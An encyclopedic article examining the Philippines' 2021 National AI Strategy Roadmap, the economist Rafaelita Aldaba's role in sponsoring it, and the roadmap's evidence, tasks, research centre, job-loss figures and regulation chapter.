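# The Philippines' 2021 National AI Roadmap and Rafaelita Aldaba

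## How the roadmap was made and what it found wrong

The Philippine Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap, a plan for artificial intelligence (AI), on 5 May 2021. The 57-page roadmap assigns government agencies 42 tasks aimed at making the Philippines a centre for AI research and data analysis in Southeast Asia. DTI's *National AI Strategy*, the full text of the roadmap, uses "AI" to mean software that does one narrow job, such as making a medical diagnosis, filtering spam or predicting when a factory machine will break down. Rafaelita Aldaba, an economist who was then DTI's undersecretary for competitiveness and innovation, led the group that commissioned the work.

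### From trade policy to an AI plan

Aldaba worked in trade economics before AI. She was a senior research fellow at the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a state think tank, and its acting vice president from 2012. Her papers there covered subjects including trade liberalisation, competition policy, foreign investment and small firms, according to PIDS's *Trade experts tapped for DTI posts*. She then moved to DTI as assistant secretary for industry development. President Rodrigo Duterte signed her appointment as undersecretary on 15 February 2019, according to Inquirer News' *Duterte appoints new set of gov't officials* (2019).

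In that post she helped lead the Inclusive Innovation Industrial Strategy (i3S), which put innovation at the centre of the country's industrial policy. According to DTI's *About the Undersecretary*, she also led the department's work on start-ups, regional innovation centres and preparing industries for digital technology. The AI roadmap came out of i3S, and DTI's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2021), the press release for the launch, presents it as part of that strategy. The roadmap's objectives reflect this origin in industrial policy, since the first of the five is to keep local industries competitive and the last is to draw large companies to the country.

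At an economic briefing in the presidential palace in July 2019, Aldaba said that "a few people" had drawn up a very broad roadmap and that a task force of seven agencies would refine it. Parrocha's *Gov't crafting AI road map to improve PH productivity* lists the seven as DTI, the departments of agriculture, education, science and technology (DOST), and information and communications technology (DICT), the Commission on Higher Education, and the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), the government's planning agency. Aldaba hoped to have the task force in place by August. The outside bodies due to help included the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a business school in Manila, and a science programme of the US aid agency.

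Early in December 2019 Aldaba led the signing of an agreement with two data scientists at AIM, Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara, to formulate the roadmap. The task force was still only planned. BusinessMirror reported that it "will be created", now with academics and industry representatives as well as officials. The two scientists promised a process driven by data and consultation, which included focus groups with more than 30 executives and company founders from the country's three main island groups, Luzon, Visayas and Mindanao. The latest statistics in the roadmap are from October and the third quarter of 2020, so the writing continued until at least the end of that year.

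The launch took place online. The morning's programme, DTI's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Roadmap* (2021), lists Aldaba for the opening remarks, Trade Secretary Ramon Lopez for the keynote, and Legara and Monterola for the presentation of the roadmap. The heads of the outsourcing industry's association and the association of state universities were among those invited to react. Crismundo's *DTI eyes PH as AI powerhouse in region* (2021) attributes the launch speech to Lopez. In it, DTI thanked Legara and Monterola for "research and analyses" and for helping to put together the plan with its pillars, dimensions and tasks, but did not thank a task force.

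Aldaba was therefore the roadmap's sponsor more than its writer. The other agencies' influence on the text is harder to establish. In its newsletter on the launch, DTI called the roadmap a collaborative initiative of several departments, and a footnote in the roadmap records a discussion with the agency for technical training. Yet the last chapter recommends that the government set up an AI Council of agencies, universities and companies to steer the work, which suggests that no such body was already steering it.

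### The Philippine Innovation Act

At the roadmap's launch, DTI called it a "key manifestation" of the *Philippine Innovation Act*, or Republic Act 11293, which Duterte signed on 17 April 2019. The Act makes innovation a central aim of development policy, especially for micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), which make up 99% of Philippine firms. It also creates a 25-seat National Innovation Council. The president chairs the council, the head of NEDA is vice-chair, and the trade secretary is a member.

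The Act does not use the term "AI", and the closest of its fifteen priority areas is the "digital economy". More important for what came later, Congress had the council, not DTI, write a national innovation strategy. The strategy must look at least ten years ahead, every agency must comply with it, and the council may assign parts of it to particular agencies. DTI's duties under the Act are modest: to find promising firms and help them enter foreign markets, to coordinate with DOST on services for small firms, and to help NEDA draft the implementing rules.

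The Act gave DTI a purpose for a roadmap but no power to impose it. Most of the 42 tasks fall at least partly to other departments, and the Act does not require those departments to follow DTI's instructions. DTI did not control the money either. The Act provides for an Innovation Fund, with an initial one billion pesos if the budget allows, but the council administers it, and Congress meant it for enterprises whose inventions benefit the poorest.

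### The state of the country in 2020

DTI based its account of the starting point mostly on international rankings and consultants' estimates. The main figures are below as the roadmap gives them, each with a note on what it covers.

| Indicator | Philippines | Comparison | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile download speed, October 2020 | 17.83 Mbps (111th of 139) | World average 39.18 Mbps | Connectivity |
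| Fixed broadband speed, October 2020 | 27.07 Mbps (107th of 176) | World average 87.84 Mbps | Connectivity |
| Digital Quality of Life Index, 2020 | 66th of 85 | 5th of 6 in Southeast Asia | Internet access, electronic security, online government |
| Global Open Data Index | 30% of the maximum score | – | Publication of government data |
| UN e-Government Development Index | 77th of 193 | Singapore 11th | Online public services |
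| Spending on research and development | Under 0.2% of GDP | 0.76% average for the region | Research in all fields |
| Global Innovation Index, 2020 | 50th of 131 | 4th of 29 lower-middle-income economies | Innovation in general |
| Investment in AI per head | Under 1 US cent | Thailand 37 cents, Malaysia 23, Indonesia 20, Vietnam 2 | AI |

Seven of the eight rows would look the same if AI did not exist. DTI included them because AI needs fast connections, data and researchers, which is a sound but limited reason. A company that runs its software in a distant data centre cannot do much with it over a poor line, and Philippine speeds were 46% of the world average on mobile networks and 31% on fixed ones. But these are only preconditions, and a country can have fast broadband and hardly any AI. National averages are also a poor guide to the connections of the Manila banks and outsourcing firms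 that were likely to use AI first.

The open-data score also needs careful reading, because it covers only government data. The index rates governments on whether their datasets are openly licensed, machine-readable, downloadable, current, public and free of charge. A low score matters to researchers and start-ups that want official statistics or maps, but less to a retailer or manufacturer, which would train its software largely on its own records. DTI reports complaints from small firms that larger ones have an advantage because they hold more customer data, but it gives no figure for this advantage.

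The roadmap's figure for research spending, "less than 0.2%" of GDP, was out of date. In November 2021, six months after the launch, DOST (2021) published survey results that put spending at 0.16% in 2015 and 0.32% in 2018, so the roadmap's figure matches the older year. The science secretary, Fortunato de la Peña, was also still using 0.16% in April 2021, as reported in Manila Bulletin's *DOST* (2021). Even the newer figure is less than half the regional average, so the roadmap's complaint about low spending still holds, though less strongly. Its dollar amounts are less reliable. DTI puts the recommended 2% of GDP at $5.0 billion in one chapter and $7.4 billion in another.

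### The one figure about AI

The comparison of AI investment did the most to make the Philippines look like a laggard, but it is weaker than it appears. It comes from a study by the consultancy Kearney and EDBI, the investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board. *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*, Aldaba's slide deck, lists PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, as the source of the regional investment data. Such data counts the money that investors put into AI companies, so it would probably miss what a bank spends on paying its own programmers to build a fraud detector.

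The amounts are also very small. The roadmap puts the population at 110 million, so less than one cent a head comes to less than $1.1 million for the whole country, and a single start-up raising a few million dollars would have lifted the Philippines past Vietnam. It is also unclear what period the figures cover. The roadmap labels its chart 2019, and SGGP's *ASEAN faces wide AI gap as Vietnam and Philippines lag behind*, a news report on the study, uses the same year, but EDBI (2020) described the regional average of $2 a head as investment between 2015 and 2019. The gap with Thailand is large on either reading, but it is a gap in venture funding and a poor guide to how many firms use AI. Aldaba's slides report more than 50 Philippine start-ups using AI as a core technology, and they show Union Bank's automated branches and a "smart factory" at the manufacturer Ionics.

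Kearney asked about AI use in a survey of more than 110 AI users, providers and investors, and in interviews with people at more than 25 companies and agencies. It concluded that 83% of Southeast Asia was at an early stage of adoption, a category that runs from no interest to pilot projects. Aldaba repeated this regional figure in her slides. The sample was too small, and spread over too many countries, to support a separate estimate for the Philippines.

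The Philippines had done better in another AI index, the 2019 Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles. When she signed the agreement with the two scientists, Aldaba pointed out that the country ranked third in Southeast Asia. It was 50th of 194 overall, behind Singapore and Malaysia but ahead of Thailand and Indonesia, according to Bangkok Post's *Thailand 56th in AI readiness index*. The index rates how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services, and it also leaves out what companies do. Its 11 measures fall under governance, infrastructure and data, skills, and public services, according to Digital Watch's *Government AI Readiness Index 2019 released*.

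A year later the Philippines had dropped to 74th, sixth among the Southeast Asian countries, in the table that ASEAN (2024) compiled from the index. Brunei rose from 121st to 49th in the same twelve months. Governments do not change that fast, so part of the Philippine fall probably reflects a change in the scoring. Neither ranking appears in the roadmap. (The country was back at 49th, of 195, by December 2025, as Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported.)

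The roadmap's case for urgency also came from consultancies. Kearney projected that AI could add 12%, or $92 billion, to Philippine GDP by 2030. PwC estimated a worldwide gain of $15.7 trillion, and the claim that AI would drive 70% of the disruption from new technology comes from an executive survey by NewVantage Partners. All three firms sell technology advice to companies. DTI says in one passage that the gain Kearney projected depends on "favorable actions", but omits this condition in another.

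The roadmap gives no count of Philippine firms that use AI, by size or by industry. The seven measures DTI proposed for tracking the roadmap's success do not include one either, so there was no baseline for checking later whether adoption had risen.

### Five barriers to adoption

DTI gives several reasons why companies hold back from AI. Many managers do not know what AI and data science are and cannot picture what the technology would do for their products, so they will not pay for it. Those who know more about it worry that their staff will resist a change that threatens jobs. Local examples are scarce, and although news of AI abroad is easy to find, Philippine firms see little in it that resembles their own business.

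Another barrier is the shortage of equipment and staff. Small firms cannot afford computing power or software for analysing their sales. Firms of every size compete for too few data analysts and engineers, many of whom lack the business sense to make a project profitable. Larger companies can afford digital systems but lack what DTI calls a data strategy, so they buy the systems before deciding which business goal they should serve. The fifth barrier is legal uncertainty, since the country had a data privacy law from 2012 but no complete set of rules for AI.

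All of this is plausible, but DTI cites no evidence for the five barriers in the roadmap or its 72 footnotes. Some of the barriers may have come from the focus groups. DTI credits them only with the research projects it recommends for each industry, but it mentions that manufacturers in the groups complained about the cost of sensors for monitoring machines, which fits the point about equipment. Thirty-odd executives can establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is among the country's firms, 99% of which are MSMEs. People who agree to spend an afternoon discussing AI also probably know more about it than most.

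A survey would have helped with a contradiction in the list. DTI writes under the heading of local examples that firms do not know what AI could do for them, but under resources it writes that many small firms are familiar with the uses of AI in their industry and cannot afford it. Both may be true of different firms, and they would need different help. Demonstrations and training would help a company that has never heard of demand forecasting, while one that knows about it but cannot pay for it needs cheap computing or a subsidy.

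The Kearney study, which DTI cites repeatedly, also found five obstacles for the region, but they match DTI's poorly. EDBI's summary lists "stifling data governance" among them, whereas DTI complains that the rules are incomplete. DTI and EDBI disagree more sharply about staff. DTI says the scarcity of data experts has restricted most, if not all, of the industries that have begun to invest in AI. EDBI called the talent gap overestimated and closing fast, because companies could buy ready-made models and retrain people who already knew the business. Monterola and Legara had a professional stake in this question. Their institute runs a master's programme in data science, which the roadmap presents as a model for government support, and a two-day executive course called "Leading with Data Science", which it cites as an example of the training that company leaders need.

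## The plan for a regional AI hub: infrastructure, research and workforce

DTI wanted the Philippines to become an "AI Center of Excellence" for Southeast Asia. In the launch speech that DTI published, Trade Secretary Lopez said Filipinos would process and analyse data for clients around the world. He said this work would become the country's next "higher-paying service-winner" after business process outsourcing (BPO), the call-centre and back-office work that the Philippines does for foreign companies.

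The idea has some logic, since the outsourcing firms already had foreign clients. Crismundo reported that Lopez cited the sector's strength as a reason for the country to pursue data processing. But a call-centre agent needs long retraining before building a forecasting model. Ibañez (2021) reported in *Philippines plans to establish artificial intelligence research center* that Rey Untal, the head of the outsourcing association, said professionals lacked opportunities to learn such skills. DTI's evidence that the switch was possible was thin, consisting of AIM's master's programme in data science and other universities' plans to start similar ones.

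DTI never defined a "center of excellence". It came closest in the research chapter, where it treated journal articles, patents and similar outputs as the main signs of progress towards the goal. A country could produce many of these and still sell little data analysis abroad.

### What a 12% gain assumes

The economic case rests on Kearney's projected gain of 12%, or $92 billion, by 2030. Aldaba's slides label the percentage as a share of 2030 GDP, which implies a GDP of about $767 billion that year ($92 billion / 0.12). DTI puts GDP at the time of writing at about $370 billion, so Kearney assumed that the economy would slightly more than double in ten years, growing by about 7.6% a year in dollars, including inflation. It is unclear from the label whether the $767 billion already includes the gain from AI.

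This assumption has held up fairly well. IMF (2025) put GDP at $494.3 billion for 2025 and projected $632.8 billion for 2028. Two more years at the last projected growth rate would bring it to almost $750 billion in 2030. The estimate for 2026 has since come down from $535.5 billion to about $512 billion, so GDP in 2030 may be somewhat lower.

The 12% projection is harder to defend. EDBI, Kearney's partner in the study, said the region's gains depended on "razor-sharp execution" and on removing the obstacles the study had found. The study came out seven months before the roadmap, so the $92 billion figure is an estimate of what AI in general might add to the economy, and nobody estimated how much the roadmap's 42 tasks would add. Kearney projected the same 12% gain for Indonesia and Vietnam, and gains of between 13% and 18% for Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The Philippine gain was the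 smallest of the six in dollars.

Later estimates are lower. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines Could Unlock ₱1.8 Trillion in Growth Through AI* (2025) reports an estimate of $31 billion by the London research agency Public First, or 7% of gross value added, a measure close to GDP. The United Nations Development Programme's *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines* gives $50.7 billion by 2030 for "key industries". The three figures do not measure quite the same thing. Public First's, for example, implies an economy of about $440 billion, well below the size Kearney assumed for 2030. Even so, estimates that differ by a factor of three are not much use for deciding how much a government should spend.

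### Two pillars and 42 tasks

DTI arranged the roadmap in four layers. The top layer has two pillars from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the British news company Tortoise Media. "Innovation" covers research and development, and "implementation" covers the people, infrastructure and operating conditions that a country needs to use AI. The next three layers are four dimensions (fields of action), seven imperatives (aims) and the 42 tasks.

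| Dimension | Imperative | Tasks | Agencies named most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure (12 tasks) | Build a robust network | 1–5 | DICT |
| | Improve access to data and its use | 6–12 | DOST |
| Research and development (15 tasks) | Push the boundaries of AI | 13–15 | DOST, Commission on Higher Education |
| | Accelerate innovation with AI | 16–27 | DTI, DOST |
| Workforce development (12 tasks) | Transform education | 28–34 | Commission on Higher Education, DOST |
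| | Upskill and reskill workers | 35–39 | DTI, DOST, technical training agency |
| Regulation (3 tasks) | Build an AI "conscience" | 40–42 | DTI, DOST, NEDA |

The tables name DOST in 33 of the 42 tasks and DTI in 26. Only four tasks are assigned to a single agency, and none of those is DTI's. For the other 38, the tables don't show which of the named agencies should act first or be responsible if the task fails.

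DTI left the index's third pillar, investment, out of the roadmap's structure. It reasoned that, under the index, writing a national strategy already counts as investment, and that many of the tasks involve spending anyway. The task tables list agencies but no budgets or deadlines.

### Connections and data

The first five tasks concern the internet. DICT should make it cheaper and better for everyone, and should work with other agencies on secure connections for industry, government offices, universities and research institutes. DTI set a target of at least 1 megabit per second (Mbps) for both downloads and uploads in every household. "Critical zones" (economic zones, government offices, universities and research institutes) should at least match the world average, which was then about 40 Mbps on mobile networks and 90 Mbps on fixed lines.

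A gigabyte of data takes more than two hours to send at 1 Mbps and a minute and a half at 90 Mbps. The household target is about coverage, since the average mobile download speed in the Philippines was already almost 18 times the target in 2020. The target for critical zones is more demanding and rises as internet speeds increase in the rest of the world. DTI relied on two existing DICT programmes to reach both targets, the National Broadband Plan and a free public Wi-Fi scheme. It also recommended treating internet service as a public utility, like water and electricity, but did not make this a task.

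The other seven tasks in this dimension concern data. Agencies should publish their data in a form ready for analysis, in line with House Bill 7786, then before Congress. DOST and DICT should build a National Data Center, where government, universities and companies could store and exchange datasets. They should also invest in a National Research Cloud, which would give researchers and MSMEs computing power at low cost. DTI took the idea for the cloud from a proposal Stanford University researchers made to the US government in March 2020.

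DTI hoped that private companies would also link their data to the new centre, such as hospital, airline and supply-chain records. This was its answer to small firms that complained about their larger competitors' control of customer data. It is the weakest part of the data plan, because DTI proposed no payment or legal duty to make large retailers share data that gives them an advantage. The only condition task 11 sets for access to sensitive datasets is a clear value to business or society. DTI dealt with privacy separately, under regulation.

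### Research and start-ups

DTI defined applied research as work expected to find a use within three years, and basic research as work expected to take longer. It would judge basic research by journal articles and conference papers, and applied research mainly by patents, jobs, company investment and money earned or saved. The three basic research tasks involve funding work on algorithms, recruiting foreign experts and hosting international conferences.

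Much of the research dimension aims to bring universities and companies together. The model is CRADLE, a DOST programme that requires universities and research institutes to work with a Philippine company on a practical problem. DTI praised CRADLE for making the company adopt the resulting software. Task 17 would reward universities for placing students in firms, as AIM does with its data science students. Those students worked on 25 projects in two years, with a potential value of $10 million in 2019 and $40 million in 2020. The amounts come from the programme's own stakeholders and are only potential, so they are weak evidence for spending public money on similar schemes.

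The roadmap contains five tasks for supporting start-ups, ranging from office space and hackathons to tax breaks and easier visas for foreign founders. One proposal is for the government to invest in private venture capital funds as a limited partner, an investor who takes no part in running the fund. In return, the funds would have to invest more in the Philippines.

DTI also listed research projects under 33 headings in manufacturing, agriculture, services, healthcare, education and government. They include predicting where fish will be, choosing sites for schools, and helping embassies spot overseas workers who may need assistance. EDBI had warned that 80% of AI's potential value comes from fewer than 20% of its uses, and advised organisations to choose the best ones first. DTI left the ranking of its projects to review panels of local and foreign scientists.

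### The National Center for AI Research

Under Task 27, DTI, DOST, DICT, NEDA and the Commission on Higher Education are to build a National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR). DTI calls the centre "central" to the plan in its online summary, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

N-CAIR would employ full-time research scientists and engineers, including well-known experts from abroad. They would work on new algorithms and on problems brought by companies and public agencies, and would train specialists for both. The centre would build and run the National Data Center and the National Research Cloud, and would have its own supercomputers. MSMEs could bring their data and get help building software from it. Multinational companies could use the centre to explore joint research with the government and universities. Its first technical fields would include computer vision, language processing and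 "public opinion monitoring". DTI does not explain "public opinion monitoring", which has more obvious uses for a government than for a small business.

DTI proposed a government-funded AI programme that would begin before the centre existed. It would collect ideas through hackathons, focus groups and short projects, then finance more substantial research with advice from foreign referees. Successful projects would show what a permanent centre was for and help attract multinationals. Ibañez reported that, at the launch, Monterola named five priorities for the centre's first three to five years: farming and aquaculture, transport and cities, manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management.

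It is less clear who would run N-CAIR. The roadmap assigns its creation to government agencies and does not mention private control. In the launch speech, Lopez called the centre "private sector-led", and Monterola told the same audience that private companies would run it. Lopez expected consultancy fees to sustain the work, and companies to share the centre's equipment instead of buying their own. A year later, Lopez said the country's top conglomerates, which he did not name, would pay for the centre. BusinessMirror's *DTI begins preps for AI research hub* (2022) put the cost at $20 million.

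Private leadership would bring in money that DTI did not have, and companies would supply practical problems to work on, which suited Lopez's wish for "market-driven research". But a centre that depends on fees has reason to prefer clients who can pay them, and many MSMEs cannot. It also has little reason to spend years on basic research. Through the data centre, the companies in charge could also end up managing government records and their competitors' data. DTI's roadmap included no rules for handling such conflicts of interest.

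### Schools and workers

The workforce dimension has seven tasks for education and five for people already at work. DTI wanted secondary schools to require programming and data analysis, and university students in every subject to take an introductory course in data science. It also called for more master's and doctoral students in the field.

A shortage of teachers limited the plan, because very few institutions trained them to teach data science. DTI proposed a public training programme combining online courses with live discussions, but did not estimate how many teachers the schools would need. Even with enough teachers, the results would take years. A child who started secondary school in 2021 at the age of 12 would finish university in about 2031, a year after the date of Kearney's forecast.

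Responsibility for education is also unclear. In the roadmap, the Commission on Higher Education has a role in six of the seven education tasks, and DTI has a role in one. Aldaba's slides list only DTI and DOST for the same imperative, leaving out the commission and the Department of Education.

Any gains before 2030 would therefore depend mostly on adults. DTI proposed short courses for each industry, which workers could take one at a time and combine into a larger qualification. The most basic courses would teach staff to explore data in programs such as Excel or Power BI. The next level would cover simple statistical models and database queries, and specialists would go on to a graduate degree. Companies would get incentives to train their employees or send them to graduate school. DTI did not specify the incentives, but it mentioned a voluntary levy that would finance training within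 an industry. Because the levy would be voluntary, a firm could refuse to pay it and then hire workers its competitors had trained.

### What a small factory would get

To see how the parts of the plan would work together, suppose a packaging company in a provincial town has 40 workers and six machines, and loses several days of production whenever a machine breaks down. The owner has heard of AI but has never seen it used in a factory like this one.

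Help would begin with a display of AI-equipped machinery, which DTI calls a "museum", and a directory of suppliers. Research institutes around the country would hold free or subsidised workshops every quarter. The owner could then borrow sensors from an equipment-lending shop that DTI and DOST would set up, and use them to record the machines' vibration and temperature. Meanwhile, an employee could take one of the short courses in data analysis.

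The next step is predictive maintenance. Software compares the sensor readings with those that came before earlier breakdowns, and warns when a similar pattern appears. In the Kearney figures that DTI reproduces, this cuts maintenance costs by more than 30%. The factory needs storage for the readings, enough computing power to analyse them and someone to build the model, all of which N-CAIR would supply under the roadmap. A small firm also has far too few breakdowns for the software to learn from, since six machines that each fail once a year produce only six examples. It cannot solve this alone, but N-CAIR could help by pooling records from many similar factories. The natural place to collect them is the National Data Center, which would also be part of N-CAIR.

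Without N-CAIR, the company would be left with borrowed sensors and an employee who can chart the readings. This is useful because a steadily rising temperature may be enough reason to call a mechanic, but it is not yet AI. The owner could look for a university partner through CRADLE or buy a ready-made service from a commercial provider, though DTI proposed no subsidy for buying one. DTI did not launch its research centre until July 2024 (DTI, 2024), so for the first three years a firm like this would have had to rely on the alternatives.

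Even the early steps were uncertain. The museum and the equipment loans are among the recommended manufacturing projects but not among the 42 numbered tasks, and DTI wrote only that it "can" set up the lending shop. The factory's internet connection was also uncertain. Task 3 sets speeds of about 40 and 90 Mbps for industry in general, but with an emphasis on economic zones, and DTI's statement of the overall goal mentions those speeds only for critical zones. A factory in an ordinary town could not count on being among the first to get a fast connection.

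### Targets, money and oversight

Only two of DTI's seven measures of success have both a number and a date. The Philippines was 50th in the Global Innovation Index in 2020, and DTI expected it to reach the top 30, and the top three in Southeast Asia, within five years. The other target was for at least five major companies in technology, manufacturing or agriculture to set up in the country by 2023 as a result of the roadmap. A major technology company meant one of the world's 100 most valuable companies, such as Apple, Samsung or Microsoft.

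Both are poor tests of the plan. The innovation index covers institutions, education, infrastructure and much else, so a country can rise or fall in the ranking for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the company target, a large corporation had less than three years to choose and open a site. DTI also did not explain how it would know that a company had come because of the roadmap, or whether a new laboratory would count if the company already had a Philippine office, as Microsoft and IBM did.

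The other measures are looser. DTI would track internet speed, education rankings, labour market efficiency and the number of new AI-based businesses or offices with annual revenue of at least $10 million, but it gave no target for that number. The last measure combines the financial return on AI with an index of its effects on lives, education and inequality between regions. That index would first have to be designed.

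DTI suggested that the country spend an extra $0.8 billion a year, about 38.5 billion pesos, on research and development. By its figures, this would raise R&D spending from about 0.2% to 0.4% of GDP, still well short of the 1% and 2% it cites as benchmarks. The extra amount is more than 38 times the initial Innovation Fund in the *Philippine Innovation Act* and 40 times what the conglomerates were later supposed to pay for N-CAIR.

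DTI did not specify how much of the $0.8 billion would go to each task, how much was for AI rather than research in general, or how much should come from the government rather than companies. To support the request, it wrote that AI investments in other countries had returned 20% to 40%, but it cited no source. It also promised that the spending would "immediately bear fruit", which is hard to reconcile with its view that applied research can take up to three years and basic research longer.

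The proposed AI Council would oversee the plan and decide where research money should go. Its government members would include DTI, DOST, DICT, NEDA, the Commission on Higher Education and the technical training agency. DTI did not specify what the council could do if a department ignored a task, but it set out detailed qualifications for members. Academics would need publications in AI and completed projects with industry, and officials would need advanced degrees, preferably doctorates. Business representatives would need a record of successful work with universities on new problems, which few owners of small firms would have.

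## Job losses, ethics and regulation in the roadmap and in Aldaba's statements

DTI and Aldaba gave more attention to job losses than to any other harm AI might do. DTI took its main figures from a February 2017 article by Suraj Moraje, which it attributes to the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm. According to these figures, machines could do 48% of Philippine employees' work, equivalent to 18.2 million jobs. Agriculture and related work account for 6 million of these, retail for 3.4 million and manufacturing for 2.4 million. Manufacturing has the highest share of automatable work, at 61%.

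### What the job figures measure

McKinsey counted work activities and converted them into jobs. If a machine can do half of what each of two packers does, McKinsey would count that as one job, although the employer may keep both packers and give them other work. Aldaba blurred this distinction in her slides by describing the 2.4 million as "jobs at risk" and as 61% of manufacturing employment.

The figures also describe what is technically possible, without saying when it might happen. DTI adds that automation on this scale depends on machinery and connected sensors already being in place. Many farms lack this equipment. In a later slide deck, *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Transformation*, Aldaba (2025) reported that only one in ten cacao and coffee farmers used mechanised technology. For those crops at least, AI is a distant threat to employment, because ordinary machinery would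 have to come first.

DTI was more worried about young people. It cited an AIM working paper that put the automation risk for workers aged 15 to 24 at 76%, and feared that youth unemployment would rise as a result. It did not explain whether 76% is the share of young workers at high risk or their average risk.

The biggest gap is the lack of an estimate of job losses in BPO, even though DTI noted that lawmakers who spoke about AI mostly feared job losses, especially in outsourcing. DTI's table of profitable uses of AI, taken from Kearney, includes software that lets customers solve their own problems, which cuts the cost of customer service by 21% to 30%. This saves money for the companies that buy customer service, but it may mean less work for the Philippines, which sells it to foreign companies.

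DTI contrasted these losses with 10 million new jobs in data science and data analysis between 2018 and 2023, but did not say where the jobs would be. The McKinsey figures imply a Philippine workforce of about 38 million (18.2 million / 0.48). Ten million jobs would be more than a quarter of that, so the figure must cover a much larger area than the Philippines.

DTI was more open about the quality of future work. It expected more Filipinos to freelance through online platforms and warned that they could face isolation, discrimination, overwork and weaker bargaining power. Yet one of its seven measures of success is a more flexible labour market with elastic working hours, and none of the workforce tasks protects freelancers. Only task 39 deals directly with automation. Under it, DTI, NEDA and the technical training agency would identify vulnerable jobs and the skills people need to learn.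 The task does not involve the Department of Labor or include income support for people who lose their jobs.

### Aldaba's case that AI creates jobs

Aldaba set out her reasoning in a diagram with three effects. AI displaces some workers by doing their tasks. It also makes new products possible, and these create tasks that need new skills. In the third, an income effect, demand for goods grows and companies hire people to produce more of them. Aldaba wrote that AI was "not here to destroy jobs" and concluded that policy should favour technology that assists workers over technology that replaces them.

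Economists widely accept that all three effects exist. Employment grows only if the new tasks and the extra demand together create more jobs than AI displaces. Aldaba did not estimate any of the three effects for the Philippines. Suppose new machines let 70 workers in a cannery produce what 100 produced before. Sales would have to rise by 43% before the cannery employed 100 people again. Lower prices might increase sales that much in a growing export market, but probably not in a town where people already buy as much tinned fish as they want.

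The extra demand may also arise abroad. When a Manila call centre automates its work and lowers its prices, its foreign clients get the savings and may spend them in their own countries. The Philippines gains if the lower prices bring in enough new contracts, but the people who lose work may not be the ones who get the new jobs.

The policy step requires the government to tell the two kinds of technology apart and reward the right one. This is hard because the same software can be either. A program that drafts replies for a call-centre agent makes the agent faster, and the employer can then take on more customers or cut staff. None of the roadmap's tasks on workers or regulation ties public support to what a company does with its employees.

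Aldaba's examples give mixed evidence on whether automation eliminates jobs. She reported that Union Bank kept its branches when it automated them and retrained its tellers as "brand ambassadors", but she did not report how many tellers it had before and after. In the same slides, she praised the Ionics factory for running with "limited human intervention".

### Unequal access and other risks

By 2023 Aldaba was speaking more about who would be able to use AI. At an Asian Development Bank skills forum that year, while still trade undersecretary, she said that some students lacked devices or an internet connection, and that students and teachers differed widely in digital skills. Talavera reported in *Policies needed to close digital divide* that she also called for rules to hold schools and AI providers responsible for how they use AI. She wanted regular audits of AI systems in education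 for bias, and informed consent from students and parents. These proposals were more specific than anything in the roadmap's regulation chapter, although they applied only to education.

In June 2025, as an adviser to the Department of Education, Aldaba presented a longer list of risks, covering biased software, job losses, deepfakes, fraud, cyberattacks, energy use and widening inequality. Citing the International Monetary Fund, she said that AI affected 40% of jobs in emerging markets, and she expected many clerical roles to decline quickly. In the earlier McKinsey figures, farm and factory work had stood out instead.

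One slide presented a survey of 2,778 AI researchers and a list of concerns that included "losing human control over AI". Aldaba proposed nothing to deal with that risk. Her recommendations were mainly economic. She called for shared computing for small firms, grants for start-ups, retraining, and a national marketplace for ready-made AI models and data, and she wanted the government to make AI part of an updated industrial policy. The safeguards she recommended were privacy rules for pupils' data and lessons in AI ethics.

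### Two pages on regulation

The roadmap's chapter on regulation takes up about two of its 57 pages. DTI titled it "Build an AI Ecosystem 'Conscience'", but two of its three tasks are about business:

| Task | Content | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Make sure companies, especially MSMEs, can compete freely in markets that depend on AI and data | DTI, DOST, NEDA |
| 41 | Revise business regulations so that companies can launch new products and platforms more easily | DTI, DOST, NEDA |
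| 42 | Set up a committee of experts on data and AI ethics | DICT, DOST, NEDA and DTI's intellectual property office, with the national science academy and the human rights and privacy commissions |

Task 40 could still protect the public, since a company that controls most of the data in a market can overcharge its customers. In the chapter's text, DTI assigns the Philippine Competition Commission to regulate how firms collect and trade data, but it doesn't list the commission among the agencies responsible for task 40.

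The committee in task 42 would consist of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts. DTI calls them "guardians" who would limit the misuse of data and algorithms, and in particular keep AI from making inequality worse. The text describes what seems to be the same body as "a commission or an advisory board", with foreign experts to keep Philippine policy in line with ethical guidelines elsewhere. DTI did not choose between a commission, which might have the power to investigate a company and order changes, and an advisory board, which can only recommend them.

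DTI also recommended "exploring" seven requirements from a European Union (EU) white paper of February 2020: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. At a bank that uses software to decide on loans, for example, these could mean that an employee would be able to overrule the software, and that the bank would check that it still worked when the economy changed. The bank would tell applicants why it had refused them and test whether the software treated people from poorer provinces unfairly. Someone at the bank would answer for the software's mistakes. DTI did not turn the requirements into duties like these, although the white paper had proposed legal obligations for high-risk uses of AI.

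The chapter's other proposal is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a new product under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed for a limited time. DTI wanted to place it under N-CAIR. This is an odd choice, because a research centre cannot exempt a lender from banking rules or a hospital from medical ones. The regulators of those industries would have to take part, but DTI did not mention them. DTI said at the launch that companies would run the centre, in which case they would help supervise tests of their own products.

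### How limited the chapter is

DTI saw several of the main problems. It wrote that algorithms can learn and spread society's biases, and that people may need to understand how a system reached a decision about a person. It insisted that no single group should settle the ethics of AI in government, and it wanted civil society to join the discussion. The country also had some protection already in the Data Privacy Act of 2012. (DTI says lawmakers modelled the Act on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but the EU adopted that regulation only in 2016.)

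The chapter provides no means of making companies or agencies act. It contains no binding duties, no penalties, and no categories that separate a spam filter from a system that diagnoses cancer. DTI could not create legal duties in a roadmap, and it finished writing before the EU published its draft AI law in April 2021. But it could have asked Congress for a law, as it did when it backed a bill on open government data.

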